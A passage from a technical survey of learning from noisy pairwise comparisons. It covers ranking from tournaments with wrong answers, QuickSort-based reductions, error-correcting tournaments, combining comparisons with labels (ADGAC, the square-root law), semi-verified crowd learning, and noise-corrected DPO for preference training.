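Their model assumes persistent errors. Under bounded noise, a polynomial-time algorithm can reach an error of η_max + ε with about d³ · log³(1/ε) threshold queries and no assumption about the inputs. It uses the queries in binary searches to estimate an average over many points, then uses that average to correct its current halfspace. Under agnostic noise, any learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries to guarantee an error of opt + ε. This holds even for rules that mark a single point as positive, and therefore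 also for halfspaces in two dimensions.

The separation matters only for very accurate learning. With d = 2, natural logarithms and constants left out, d³ · log³(1/ε) is about 780 at ε = 1%, while 1/ε is 100. At ε = 0.0001%, d³ · log³(1/ε) is about 21,000, while 1/ε is a million.

The agnostic lower bound also depends on requiring error of at most opt + ε. If a constant multiple of opt is acceptable, Kontonis and colleagues show that about d · log(1/ε) threshold queries suffice, although their algorithm takes exponential time. Opt is measured against the oracle's labels, and threshold queries reveal only those labels. If the oracle gives the same answers under two different truths, the learner still cannot tell them apart with these queries, and the floor of ν remains.

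## Proofs about ranking a set of items from partly wrong comparisons

People often want a whole list in order, such as a hospital's waiting list or a page of search results, and a rule that predicts each pair separately may not provide one. Suppose the oracle has answered once about every pair in a set of n items. Theorists call the full set of answers a tournament, because it resembles the results of a league in which every player meets every other player once. If all the answers are right, counting wins gives the true order. But a single wrong answer can create a cycle, and then every order contradicts at least one answer.

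### The order with the fewest contradictions

A natural approach is to choose the order that contradicts the fewest answers. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) calls each contradicted answer an upset, as when a lower-ranked chess player beats a higher-ranked one. If we draw every answer as an arrow from winner to loser, the task is to find the smallest set of arrows whose reversal leaves no cycles. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem on tournaments. Noga Alon, building on work by Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman, proved that it is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm almost certainly does not exist. Trying every order is impractical even for 20 items, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

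Getting close to the minimum is much easier. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra showed in 2006 that counting wins never produces more than five times the minimum number of upsets, and that it comes arbitrarily close to that limit on some tournaments. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum. It starts from a rough order and moves single items as long as this removes upsets. It then repeatedly splits the list, and for each part it keeps the better of two orders, one assembled from the two smaller parts and one from a cruder method based on sampling. The running time is polynomial in n but doubly exponential in the precision, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

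The algorithm also needs every comparison, which for 1,000 items means 499,500 answers. Ailon (2010), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, adapted the method of Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy to request fewer answers. His version chooses its comparisons as it goes, uses only a sample of them, and has a similar guarantee.

The order with the fewest upsets fits the answers best, but it may not be the true order. The two can differ on up to a fraction 2ν of the pairs, as when predicting comparisons under agnostic noise. Finding the best-fitting order exactly, which is NP-hard, does not improve this limit.

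### QuickSort with an unreliable oracle

A much simpler method has the same guarantee on average. Ailon and Mohri (2007), in *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification*, used QuickSort, a sorting algorithm that Tony Hoare published in 1961. QuickSort picks one item at random as the pivot, compares every other item with it, and puts the items that beat the pivot on its left and the rest on its right. It then repeats this within each group until no group has more than one item.

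Suppose five items are numbered from best to worst, and the oracle's only mistake is to say that 4 beats 2. Its answers then contain one cycle, because 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2. If QuickSort picks item 3 as its first pivot, 1 and 2 go left and 4 and 5 go right. The algorithm never compares 2 with 4, so it returns the true order. If it picks item 2 first, 1 and 4 go left and 3 and 5 go right, which gives the order 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. Item 4 is now ahead of 3 as well as 2, although the oracle ranked 3 and 4 correctly. If it picks item 1 or 5 first, items 2, 3 and 4 stay in the same group. The final order therefore depends only on which of those three becomes a pivot first, and each is equally likely to do so.

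| First pivot among 2, 3 and 4 | Final order | Pairs in the wrong order | Wrong pairs if only {1, 2} against {3, 4, 5} matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.33 | 1 |

One wrong answer thus causes 1.33 wrong pairs on average. Ailon and Mohri prove that the average is never more than twice the number of wrong answers:

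expected ranking error ≤ 2 × comparison error

Both errors are fractions of all pairs in the set, and the expectation is over the random choice of pivots. The bound holds for any true order and any pattern of wrong answers from the oracle.

The factor of 2 comes from cycles. QuickSort orders some pairs directly, by the oracle's answer, and others indirectly, when a pivot sends the two items to different sides. An indirect decision matches what the oracle would have answered unless the two items and the pivot form a cycle, in which case it is the opposite. If one of the oracle's three answers in a cycle is wrong, the indirect decision is wrong for two of the three possible pivots.

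QuickSort can come very close to this limit. Suppose the oracle compares 100 items correctly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. If any of the other 98 items is the first pivot, the best and worst are separated correctly and the final order is perfect. If the best or the worst is the first pivot, which has a 2% chance, one of them ends up on the wrong side of all 99 other items. That makes 99 wrong pairs, so the average is 1.98 wrong pairs for one wrong answer. A guarantee about the average over pivots can therefore leave a small chance of a much worse result. Ailon and Mohri suggest that a more complicated algorithm might reduce the factor to 1.5.

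The factor disappears when the true order has only two levels, such as relevant and irrelevant search results, and only pairs with one item from each level count. In the example in the last column of the table, items 1 and 2 are good and the rest are bad. One wrong answer there leads to one wrong pair on average. Ailon and Mohri prove that the average number of wrong pairs always equals the number of wrong answers, because any cycle passes from good to bad exactly as often as from bad to good, so the harmful and helpful indirect decisions cancel.

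When judges disagree about which items are good, the labels vary and no ranking is free of error. The natural measure is then regret, the error beyond that of the best possible ranking. In the two-level case, Ailon and Mohri show that the expected ranking regret is at most the regret of the comparison rule. Their result requires that the truth about two items does not depend on which other items are in the set. This condition fails if people change their preference between two answers when a third is added, but the bounds on plain error do not require it.

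Earlier in 2007, Maria-Florina Balcan and co-authors had proved a regret bound with a factor of 2 for the two-level case. Their method ranks items by their number of wins, so it needs a comparison of every pair, while QuickSort needs on the order of n log n comparisons for n items. For 1,000 items whose comparisons contain no cycles, QuickSort uses about 11,000 comparisons on average, while counting wins uses 499,500.

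Ailon and Mohri also show that no deterministic method can beat the factor of 2. In a cycle of three items, each item wins once and loses once. Suppose the only good item is the one the method puts last. The oracle is then wrong about one of the two pairs containing that item, and the ranking is wrong about both. QuickSort avoids this because its random choices make each item equally likely to end up last.

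A reward model does not need this step, because it gives every item a score and scores cannot form a cycle. In the two-level setting, the ranking regret of a scoring function equals its regret on pairs, as Agarwal (2012) notes in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*. Any ranking mistakes are therefore mistakes the scoring function already makes when it predicts comparisons.

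### What random errors allow

These guarantees all concern the average pair. If errors are random and independent, theorists can prove much more, including a limit on how far any single item can be from its true place in the ranking.

The easiest case is an oracle whose errors are independent, even when the same question is repeated. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, point out that a learner can then run an ordinary sorting algorithm, ask each question on the order of log n times, and take the majority answer. Sorting 1,000 items takes at most about 10,000 comparisons, or 250,000 answers if each question is asked 25 times. With a 10% error rate, the chance that any majority is wrong is under 0.2%, so the learner recovers the exact order almost every time. Better methods need only on the order of n log n answers.

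Prior knowledge about the items reduces the number of comparisons further. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each item has a known position in d-dimensional space and that items are ranked by their distance from an unknown point, such as a person's ideal product. This also covers linear rewards. Their algorithm takes the items in random order and makes only the comparisons whose results don't follow from earlier ones. Without noise, it needs about d log n comparisons on average, instead of n log n. If each comparison, including a repeat, has an independent probability p < 1/2 of being wrong, majority votes recover the exact order with probability 1 − δ from on the order of d · log²(n/δ)/(1 − 2p)² comparisons.

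Persistent errors rule out exact recovery even when they are random. Two neighbours in the true order have the same relation to every other item. If all pairs have the same error rate, only the direct comparison between the two shows which is better, and that answer may be wrong.

Braverman and Mossel assume bounded noise, where errors on different pairs are independent and each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. They prove that with high probability, in any order that contradicts the fewest answers, the displacements of all n items add up to at most a constant times n, and no item is more than a constant times log n places from its true position.

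A simplified version of the argument moves only one item. An order that puts this item m places too high fits the answers at least as well as the true order only if at least half of the item's comparisons with the m items it passes are wrong. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, the probability of this is about 5% for four places but only 0.0007% for twenty. The full proof has to cover many items moving together, and its constants are very loose. It shows how displacement grows with n, but at a 10% error rate its explicit limit on displacement is more than eight million places, which is no use for a list of 1,000 items because none of them could move that far.

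Because no item ends up far from its true position, Braverman and Mossel can find the best-fitting order in polynomial time, although the general problem is NP-hard. The learner inserts items one at a time and searches only nearby positions. The exponent of the running time grows like 1/γ⁴, which they later improved to slightly more than 1/γ³ in *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009). This is still too slow for most purposes. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (Mao, Weed and Rigollet, 2017) analyses a faster method. If every pair has the same error rate and the learner sees N randomly chosen comparisons, the largest displacement is at most of order (n²/N) · log n · log log n. When N is proportional to the number of pairs, this bound is only slightly worse than log n.

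To decide between items i and j when errors are persistent, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm compares both with many other items k. It counts a vote for i whenever i beats k and k beats j. Each k involves new pairs and therefore new errors, so a majority of these votes can correct a wrong direct answer. Under their assumptions, the expected share of wrong pairs falls to the order of d · log n/((1 − 2p)²n). The method cannot separate items that are very close in the ranking, because too few others lie between them.

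The researchers tested the algorithm on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, which they could not collect again. With the sounds placed on a two-dimensional map, the algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons. Its ranking contradicted 31% of all the comparisons, while the map itself contradicted 23%. This is a good result for so few questions, but the researchers had fitted the map to the same similarity data, so the reduction in questions is smaller than it looks.

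### The best item in last place

All of these methods fail under a different pattern of errors. Suppose the oracle reverses every comparison that involves the best item and answers all the others correctly. The best item then comes last, although the oracle is wrong on only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a fraction of 2/n. With 1,000 items, that is 999 of 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%.

The oracle reverses every comparison involving the best item, so its answers are exactly those a perfect oracle would give if that item were the worst. They contain no cycle that could reveal the mistake, and asking about third items does not help. Counting wins, QuickSort and searching for the order with the fewest upsets all return the same order, which contradicts none of the answers. In *Spectral Ranking Using Seriation*, Fogel, d'Aspremont and Vojnovic (2014) place items next to each other if they have similar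 results against the other items. They prove that their method can recover the exact order despite some wrong answers, provided the pattern of errors is "somewhat unstructured". Here the best item's results look almost exactly like those of the worst, so the method would put the two together.

This doesn't violate the average guarantee, since the final order is wrong on 0.2% of pairs and QuickSort's bound allows 0.4%. The average displacement is also small, at about two places per item, because the best item moves 999 places and each of the others moves one. Braverman and Mossel's result for random errors also allows a constant average displacement, but the largest displacement grows like log n under their assumptions and is n − 1 here.

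Counting only the pairs in which at least one item belongs in the top k does not solve the problem. Ailon and Mohri's theorem allows this measure of error, but it then applies the same weights to the oracle's errors. For k = 1, only pairs with the best item count, and the oracle is wrong about all of them, so the bound is true but vacuous.

Someone who wants a rough picture of the full list may hardly notice one misplaced item. But if a system generates many answers and uses only the one with the highest score, the same 0.2% of wrong pairs could determine which answer it uses.

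### Tournaments that tolerate errors

If we need only a winner, we can ask far fewer questions, but fewer wrong answers can spoil the result. A single-elimination tournament with 1,024 items has ten rounds and 1,023 matches, and one wrong answer can knock out the best item. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009) also gives an example in which a bad item wins the tournament because the answers wrongly favour it in every round. For 1,024 items, this takes ten wrong answers, or about 0.002% of all possible pairs.

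Their alternative runs m single-elimination tournaments side by side, and an item drops out only after m losses. The m winners, some of which may be the same item, then play a final knockout with repeated matches. In this knockout, an item from a part of the draw with few first-phase winners has to win many times against an opponent from a part with more. Without this rule, the second-best item could win after only two wrong answers, one in the first phase and one in the final.

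For k items, setting m to about 4 ln k limits the winner's regret to at most 5.5 times the average regret per round. For single elimination, the factor is log₂ k, which is 10 for 1,024 items. The improved tournament still needs only on the order of log k rounds and k log k matches.

The guarantee is easiest to understand when one item is good and all the others are equally bad. The good item fails to win only if it wrongly loses at least m matches, including repeats. For 1,024 items, m is 28 and the tournament has at most about 130 rounds, counting repeated matches. In general, the good item wins if the oracle is wrong about it in fewer than 18% of rounds.

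Beygelzimer and colleagues assume an adversary that can give a false answer in any match, including the last one, and whose errors do not have to be random or independent. Some earlier work assumed that a faulty comparison could fail to put two items in order but could not reverse them, and other work fixed the number of lies in advance. For any deterministic tournament, an adversary that can corrupt half of the rounds can force the worst possible result, and corrupting about a third is enough if the number of rounds does not depend on the answers.

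The theorem limits only how often the adversary can answer wrongly within the tournament, which is very different from limiting ν. An oracle that reverses all of the best item's comparisons is wrong on only 0.2% of pairs, but it is wrong in every match that item plays, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

The repeated matches cause another problem if errors are persistent. Suppose the oracle always prefers one particular bad item to the good one. Suppose it also prefers that item to every other bad item, which is not a mistake because the bad items are all equally bad. That item never loses a match and wins the tournament. By the theorem's count, the oracle has given at least 28 wrong answers, but they all repeat one mistake about a single pair out of 523,776.

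## Proofs about combining comparisons with direct labels

A hospital cannot use a ranking alone to decide which patients need intensive care. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, point out that medical residents may be able to say which of two patients is in worse health, but that it takes a specialist to decide whether a patient needs intensive care. In such cases, a learner can query a comparison oracle for which of two items is more likely to be positive, and a label oracle for whether a single item is positive. Labels usually cost more, so the learner should get as much information as it can from comparisons.

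A learner that uses comparisons will always need some direct labels as well. If every patient's score rises by the same amount, no comparison between patients changes, but more patients pass a fixed cut-off. Xu and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons a learner makes, it needs at least as many labels as it would take to find the cut-off in a list already in the right order. Their algorithm comes close to this minimum if the comparisons are accurate enough.

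### Sorting first and labelling a few groups

Xu and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, count only one kind of mistake, which is preferring a negative item to a positive one. Draw two items X and X′ independently, and let h* be the true rule, with the value 1 for positive items and −1 for negative ones. Let Z be 1 if the oracle picks X and −1 if it picks X′. The wrong-pair share is then

ν′ = Pr[Z(X, X′) · (h*(X) − h*(X′)) < 0]

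This is agnostic noise, because the condition limits only the total. As Xu and colleagues note, the oracle's answers can be random or fixed. The condition is more lenient than a limit on the total error rate ν, since putting two positive items in the wrong order doesn't count against the condition's limit.

The algorithm is called ADGAC (Active Data Generation with Adversarial Comparisons). Suppose it has to label 1,000 patients with an error of at most 10%.

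1. It sorts the patients with QuickSort, from least to most likely to be positive, which takes about 11,000 comparisons. For each pair it decides at random which patient to name first, because the oracle's answer may depend on the order.
2. It cuts the sorted list into groups of size εn/2, where n is the number of patients. Here that gives 20 groups of 50.
3. It runs a binary search over the groups. It takes the middle group, requests labels for a few randomly chosen members and goes by the majority. If most are positive, the cut-off lies in this group or below it, and otherwise it lies above.
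4. When one group is left, it labels everyone above that group positive and everyone below it negative. The last group gets its own majority label.

The search visits about five groups, so if fifteen labels per group are enough, it needs 75 labels in total. A million patients would also form 20 groups and need the same 75 labels, but many more comparisons.

Sampling several members of a group makes the result depend much less on any single patient. Finding one borderline patient and comparing everybody else with that patient would be simpler, but the oracle could get all those comparisons wrong without noticeably raising ν′, because the pairs that contain any one patient are a tiny share of all pairs.

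The guarantee holds if

ν′ ≤ C · ε² · δ

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and C is a constant. The two factors come from different steps of the proof. QuickSort leaves no more wrong pairs on average than the oracle's answers contained, because the items have only two levels. An unlucky choice of pivots can do worse, and all that the average guarantees is that, with probability 1 − δ/2, the number of wrong pairs is at most 2/δ times as large. For δ = 5%, that is forty times the average, so the oracle has to be correspondingly more accurate.

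The ε² comes from the size of the groups. If two groups both contained many positives and many negatives, each positive in the lower group would form a wrong pair with each negative in the higher group. The number of these pairs would be proportional to the square of the group size, and so to ε²n². If the sorted list contains fewer wrong pairs than that, at most one group can be badly mixed, and it must be the group at the cut-off. In every other group, a few labels are enough to find the true majority.

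With a target error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, ε²δ is 0.05% of pairs. Following the proof through for noisy labels gives a C of about 1/2,300, which reduces the tolerance to about one wrong pair in 4.6 million. Since 1,000 patients form only 499,500 pairs, even one wrong pair would exceed it. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the tolerance shrinks as the target gets tighter, but not for deciding whether a particular set of comparisons is good enough.

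ADGAC labels only the items it receives, so Xu and colleagues build it into existing active learners to obtain a rule for new items. One version keeps a set of candidate rules, draws items on which they disagree, has ADGAC label those items, and discards the rules that contradict too many of the labels. Another version, for halfspaces, keeps a single candidate and draws items close to its boundary. It runs in polynomial time if the items follow a log-concave distribution, such as the Gaussian. ADGAC's mistakes may not follow any mild noise model, so the learner that uses it has to tolerate agnostic noise even if the noise in the original labels was milder.

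The table gives the query counts for learning halfspaces with d features, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and, in one entry, a factor that depends on the distribution. Here α is the Tsybakov parameter from the first section.

| Noise in the labels | Labels without comparisons | Labels with comparisons | Comparisons | Tolerated wrong-pair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, or agnostic with a total rate of order ε | d | constant | d | ε²δ |
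| Tsybakov | d/ε^(2/α−2) | 1/ε^(2/α−2) | d + 1/ε^(2/α−2) | ε^(2/α)δ |

With 50 features, a target error of 10% and α = 1/2, the Tsybakov row gives 5,000 labels without comparisons, or 100 labels and 150 comparisons. But the method that uses comparisons tolerates only a small share of wrongly ordered pairs, of order ε⁴δ, which is 0.0005% here, ignoring the constant factor.

With comparisons, the number of labels needed no longer depends on the dimension, but the total number of queries still does. Xu and colleagues show this with a comparison oracle whose answers depend only on the labels, so it reports a tie between any two items with the same label. A learner can simulate each comparison by requesting two labels. If comparisons could reduce the total number of queries far below what label-only learning requires, this simulation would give a label-only method that needs fewer labels than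 the proven minimum.

### The square-root law

The demand for a wrong-pair share of order ε² isn't a weakness of ADGAC. Suppose the oracle ranks items by some score of its own, which may differ from the true one, and the learner uses labels only to place a threshold on that ranking. In what they number Theorem 12, Xu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even the best threshold has an error of exactly

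√ν′

The theorem assumes that positives and negatives each make up at least √ν′ of the population.

For example, suppose the negatives closest to the cut-off make up 10% of the population and the positives closest to it make up another 10%. The oracle mixes these two groups evenly in one band and ranks everybody else correctly. A random pair of patients has one from each group with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2%. The oracle gets half of those pairs wrong, so ν′ is 1%.

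A threshold at the bottom of the band wrongly accepts all the negatives in it, which make up 10% of the population. A quarter of the way up, it wrongly accepts 7.5% and wrongly rejects 2.5%. Halfway up, the figures are 5% and 5%. The total error is 10% wherever the threshold sits in the band, and a threshold outside the band does no better. So even though the oracle is right on 99 pairs out of 100, no threshold on its ranking can get below 10% error.

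Other arrangements of the same number of wrong pairs cannot be worse. For a threshold at t, let P(t) be the share of the population that is positive but ranked below t, and N(t) the share that is negative but ranked above it. The threshold's error is P(t) + N(t). Suppose this is at least s for every t. A positive item at position t forms a wrong pair with every negative ranked above it, and those have a share N(t) of at least s − P(t). As t moves from the bottom of the list to the top, P(t) grows from 0 to at least s, because N(t) is 0 at the top. Adding up the wrong pairs, and doubling because either item may be drawn first,

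ν′ = 2 ∫ N dP ≥ 2 ∫₀ˢ (s − P) dP = s²

So s is at most √ν′. Xu and colleagues reach the same bound by cutting the ranking into thinner and thinner slices.

Most arrangements do much less damage. Suppose half of the population is positive, and the oracle ranks some positives, making up 1% of the population, below every negative. Each of them forms a wrong pair with half of the population, so ν′ is again 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1%. But a threshold at the true cut-off now errs only on that 1%. For the same ν′, mild confusion among many items near the cut-off harms classification more than moving a few items a long way, which creates many wrong pairs but few wrong labels. The opposite is true when only the top-ranked item matters.

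Because of the square root, accurate classification requires very few wrong pairs. Reaching 5% error requires that at most 0.25% of pairs be wrong, and reaching 1% error requires at most 0.01%. ADGAC's own condition is stricter by the factor δ and the constant, so some of that strictness may be avoidable. The ε² dependence is unavoidable as long as labels are used only to set a threshold.

### When the more frequent answer is right

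The evenly mixed band is much less of a problem if the oracle is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, because the learner can then improve the comparisons before using them. An appendix by Xu and colleagues takes this approach for Tsybakov noise. The learner collects noisy answers about which item in each of many pairs is more likely to be positive, and fits a comparison rule from a known class to those answers. For a linear score, that class consists of halfspaces over feature differences. The learner then gives the fitted rule to ADGAC in place of the oracle.

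Under Tsybakov noise, more data can push the fitted rule's error ν′ as low as ADGAC requires. The amount of data needed grows like (1/ν′)^(2/α−2), where α now describes the comparisons. For ν′ = 0.05% and α = 1/2, that factor is four million, which is then multiplied by the dimension of the comparison class. Under bounded noise only logarithmic factors remain, so the factor for the same ν′ is about 8. Both figures leave out constants. The appendix relies on the true comparison rule agreeing with the more frequent answer on every pair. Agnostic noise doesn't guarantee this, so the fitted rule may reproduce the oracle's mistakes. Since the extra step of fitting a rule turns any algorithm for agnostic comparisons into one for Tsybakov noise, Xu and colleagues analyse only agnostic comparisons in the rest of their paper.

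In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan prove a much stronger result under bounded noise. Their learner may answer "I don't know" on a small share ε of items, but with high probability it makes no mistakes on the rest. They assume that errors are persistent, because a human expert who sees the same case again will probably give the same answer. Comparisons and labels are each correct with probability at least 1/2 + λ, where λ is 1/2 − η_max in the notation used earlier.

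The learner begins by sorting a sample with the method of Braverman and Mossel, which under bounded noise leaves no item far from its true place. It treats a label as a comparison with an imaginary item that lies exactly on the cut-off, so the cut-off also gets a place in the sorted list. It then inserts a fresh set of items. Neighbours in the list may be in the wrong order, but items that are far enough apart are almost certainly in the right order, so the learner keeps only a subset of the new items that are well apart from each other and from the cut-off.

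For a halfspace, each trusted answer is a linear constraint on the unknown weights. For each new item, the learner checks whether every set of weights that satisfies the constraints gives the item the same label. If so, it assigns that label, and otherwise it leaves the item unlabeled. It repeats the procedure on the unlabeled items until few are left.

This is useful only if trusted answers determine the labels of new items often enough. Hopkins and colleagues show that they do using the inference dimension, the smallest k such that among any k items, the answers about the others always determine the label of at least one. For halfspaces in the plane, k is 5. Among any 4k = 20 items, at least 16 therefore have labels that are determined by the answers about the other 19. A new random item is no different from the items already in the sample, so its label can be inferred about three-quarters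 of the time. With noise, the proof guarantees only about 1 in 60 labels per round on average, so the learner needs more rounds. In three or more dimensions the inference dimension is infinite, so they instead assume that the items follow an s-concave distribution, a family that includes the log-concave distributions and some with fatter tails.

Comparisons are essential here, even without noise. Suppose the items lie evenly around a circle and a straight line may cut off just one of them. Labels for any finite number of items will almost certainly all be positive, so they won't show where the negative item is. A learner that then commits to labels for half of the circle has at least a 50% chance of including the negative item. Comparisons help because they show which items lie closer to the line.

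For d features, the number of queries grows roughly as d · log³(1/ε)/λ¹⁰, with logarithmic factors for the permitted failure probabilities. If the error limit is 20% per answer, λ is 0.3 and 1/λ¹⁰ is about 169,000. The running time is worse, because its exponent grows as 1/λ⁵, which is about 410 here. Hopkins and colleagues call the method efficient because the growth is polynomial for a fixed λ, but nobody could run it in this form. They attribute the problem to the sorting step, and a faster sorting method for bounded noise would fix it.

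The proof depends on assuming that errors on different pairs are independent and never more likely than right answers, which keeps every item close to its true place in the sorted list. In the evenly mixed band, by contrast, some patients in a list of 1,000 are as many as 100 places from where they belong. The learner would treat wrong answers as certain, and the resulting constraints could contradict each other or, worse, be consistent but false.

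Under Tsybakov noise, comparisons cannot reliably order items with nearly equal scores, so Hopkins and colleagues look for clusters in which every item wins about half of its comparisons. A large enough cluster must contain an item whose label follows from the others. The guarantee still holds, but their bound on the number of queries grows like 1/ε¹⁴ when the error rate approaches 1/2 in proportion to the gap between the scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that some distributions require a number of queries that grows like 1/ε, so no algorithm can always match the logarithmic number that is enough under bounded noise.

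### More labels

The learner needs labels to find the evenly mixed band, because the oracle's comparisons form a perfectly consistent ranking. About half the labels in a group from inside the band are positive, while nearly all the labels in any other group are the same. In a population of 1,000, the learner could then request labels for all 200 patients in the band and correct every mistake.

For a large population, a learner needs fewer labels if it falls back on features and learns the rule from labels, which takes about 230 of them in the earlier example with 50 features and a 1% target. The square-root law therefore limits learners that use as few labels as ADGAC does, and a learner can avoid it by using the ordinary number of labels. Xu and colleagues suggest future work on an algorithm that automatically uses labels where comparisons are noisy and comparisons where labels are noisy.

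This remedy depends on accurate labels. ADGAC's guarantee with agnostic labels requires their total error rate to be a small fraction of ε (ε/64 in the proof). If the person who labels patients shares the mistake of the people who compare them, extra labels will confirm the mistake.

### A small number of verified answers

Taking a crowd's majority answer fails when most of the crowd is wrong. Zeng and Shen cite a survey question on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which more than 60% of respondents confidently got wrong. In their model, a share q of workers is reliable, meaning that each errs with probability at most η_max on any item. The other workers can answer however they like and may coordinate.

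If q is at most one half, no method can work from these answers alone. Suppose 40% of workers are perfect, so q = 0.4, another 40% answer as if the opposite rule were true, and the remaining 20% answer at random. The answers look the same whichever of the two rules is true, so no learner can guarantee an error below 50%. Zeng and Shen show that running an agnostic learner on one label per item, ignoring the structure of the crowd, guarantees only an error of 1 − q + ε. In this example that is slightly over 60%, which is worse than guessing.

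They therefore add a trusted expert who is always right but whom the learner may consult only a few times. The difficulty in this "semi-verified" setting is choosing what to ask the expert. Suppose q = 40% of workers are reliable and err at most η_max = 2% of the time. A wrong answer can then attract at most 60% + 0.8% = 60.8% of workers on average, even if all the unreliable workers agree on it, so a much larger majority must be right. The algorithm asks a sample of workers and accepts their majority answer if about 90% of them agree, which leaves a wide margin for chance. Otherwise it consults the expert and removes every worker who was wrong.

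The expert then exposes unreliable workers who answer wrongly and split the crowd, while those who answer correctly to stay in the pool do no harm. Under Zeng and Shen's formula, the reliable share is at least 41.2% after one consultation, and applying the formula repeatedly gives a share above 70% after thirteen. From then on the algorithm relies on majority votes. The number of consultations depends on q and η_max but not on the size of the dataset.

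Once majority votes are right, the learner has clean data and can use any method for noise-free learning, whatever the distribution of items. This avoids the computational hardness that bounded and agnostic noise cause when each item has a single fixed label. To keep the number of votes per item from growing with the dataset, Zeng and Shen train three moderately accurate rules instead of one very accurate rule. For a target error of 1%, each rule may err on 5% of its own training distribution. They train the second rule mainly on items where the first does little better than guessing, and the third on items where the first two disagree. The final answer is the majority vote of the three rules.

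The version with comparisons works similarly. It runs QuickSort on the crowd's majority answers, consults the expert when the crowd is split over a pair, and then finds the cut-off by binary search with a few labels. The number of crowd labels falls from the order of d/ε to the order of log(d/ε), ignoring smaller factors. For 50 features and a 1% error target, d/ε is 5,000 and log(d/ε) is about 9. An earlier algorithm by the same two researchers achieved a similar reduction only if more than half of the workers were reliable.

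These theorems require reliable workers to be very accurate. When the algorithm removes workers who gave a wrong answer, it also removes reliable workers who made a mistake, so the reliable share grows only if such mistakes are rare. Zeng and Shen require η_max < q/16, where q is the reliable share of the crowd and η_max is the highest error rate a reliable worker can have on any item. If 40% of the crowd is reliable, each of those workers must be right more than 97.5% of the time on every item. If 20% is reliable, the figure rises to 98.75%.

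For comparisons, the same limit applies to every pair, including pairs of two positives. Any method that sorts a list has to compare neighbours directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an error rate of 2.5% means a score gap of about 3.7 between two items, so the scores of 1,000 items would have to span more than 3,600. Real lists contain near-ties, where even careful judges would break the assumption. Xu and colleagues' condition is easier to meet in this respect, because it ignores the order within each class.

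Systematic errors cause a different problem. The model divides workers into reliable and unreliable, but a person may be right about nearly everything and still share one common misconception. Such a person counts as unreliable on that subject, and if every worker has some misconception, q is zero. The algorithm also consults the expert only when the crowd is divided, so if 95% of workers make the same mistake, it accepts their answer.

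Verifying items at random would not depend on disagreement. In the earlier example, two reward rules, one for correctness alone and one for correctness and length, disagree on 20% of pairs. With 14 random pairs, there is a 96% chance that the rules disagree on at least one, and the expert's answer to that pair shows which rule is true. Rare mistakes are much harder to find this way. If the crowd is wrong on 0.1% of pairs, it takes about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

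## Proofs about learning rewards and policies from corrupted preferences

A developer who trains a chatbot on comparisons wants it to give good answers, and predicts the judges' choices only to achieve that. Theorists therefore measure the final policy by its average true reward and ask how much wrong labels can reduce that reward.

Most of the proofs cover two training methods. One is the method from the first section, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023 and which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats

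β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

as the score of answer y to prompt x, where π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this training and β is a constant, and it fits these scores with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

### A correction for uniform flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that chance then flips each recorded choice with the same probability η, which is below 1/2. This is random classification noise on top of the judges' ordinary errors. Write L(a, b) for the ordinary loss on a record stating that a beat b. The aim is a new loss, L̂, whose average over the flips equals the loss on clean data. If the judge chose a, the record is right with probability 1 − η and reversed with probability η, so L̂ has to satisfy

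(1 − η) · L̂(a, b) + η · L̂(b, a) = L(a, b)

The same equation must hold with a and b swapped. Multiplying the first equation by 1 − η and the swapped one by η, and then subtracting, removes L̂(b, a) and leaves

L̂(a, b) = [(1 − η) · L(a, b) − η · L(b, a)] / (1 − 2η)

For example, suppose η is 20% and the model gives the judge's real choice a probability of 90%. The clean loss is then 0.105. The corrected loss is −0.627 if the record is right and 3.035 if it is reversed. The average of these two values, weighted 80% and 20%, is 0.105, which equals the clean loss.

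Without the correction, the flips shrink the score gap between answers. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the best DPO fit turns a true preference probability P into P + (1 − 2P)η. With a flip rate η of 20%, a 90% preference becomes 74%, and the score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.0. An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which lowers the 90% preference further, to 64%. In all these cases the better answer still has the higher score. The correction restores the size of the gap, which determines how strongly the policy favours the better answer.

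The correction makes training noisier. For a policy with d weights and n comparisons that cover the features well, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the lost reward by a multiple of √(d/n)/(1 − 2η), where η is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40%, the learner needs 25 times as many comparisons to get the same bound as it would without flips. It also needs a value for η, which they suggest choosing by cross-validation.

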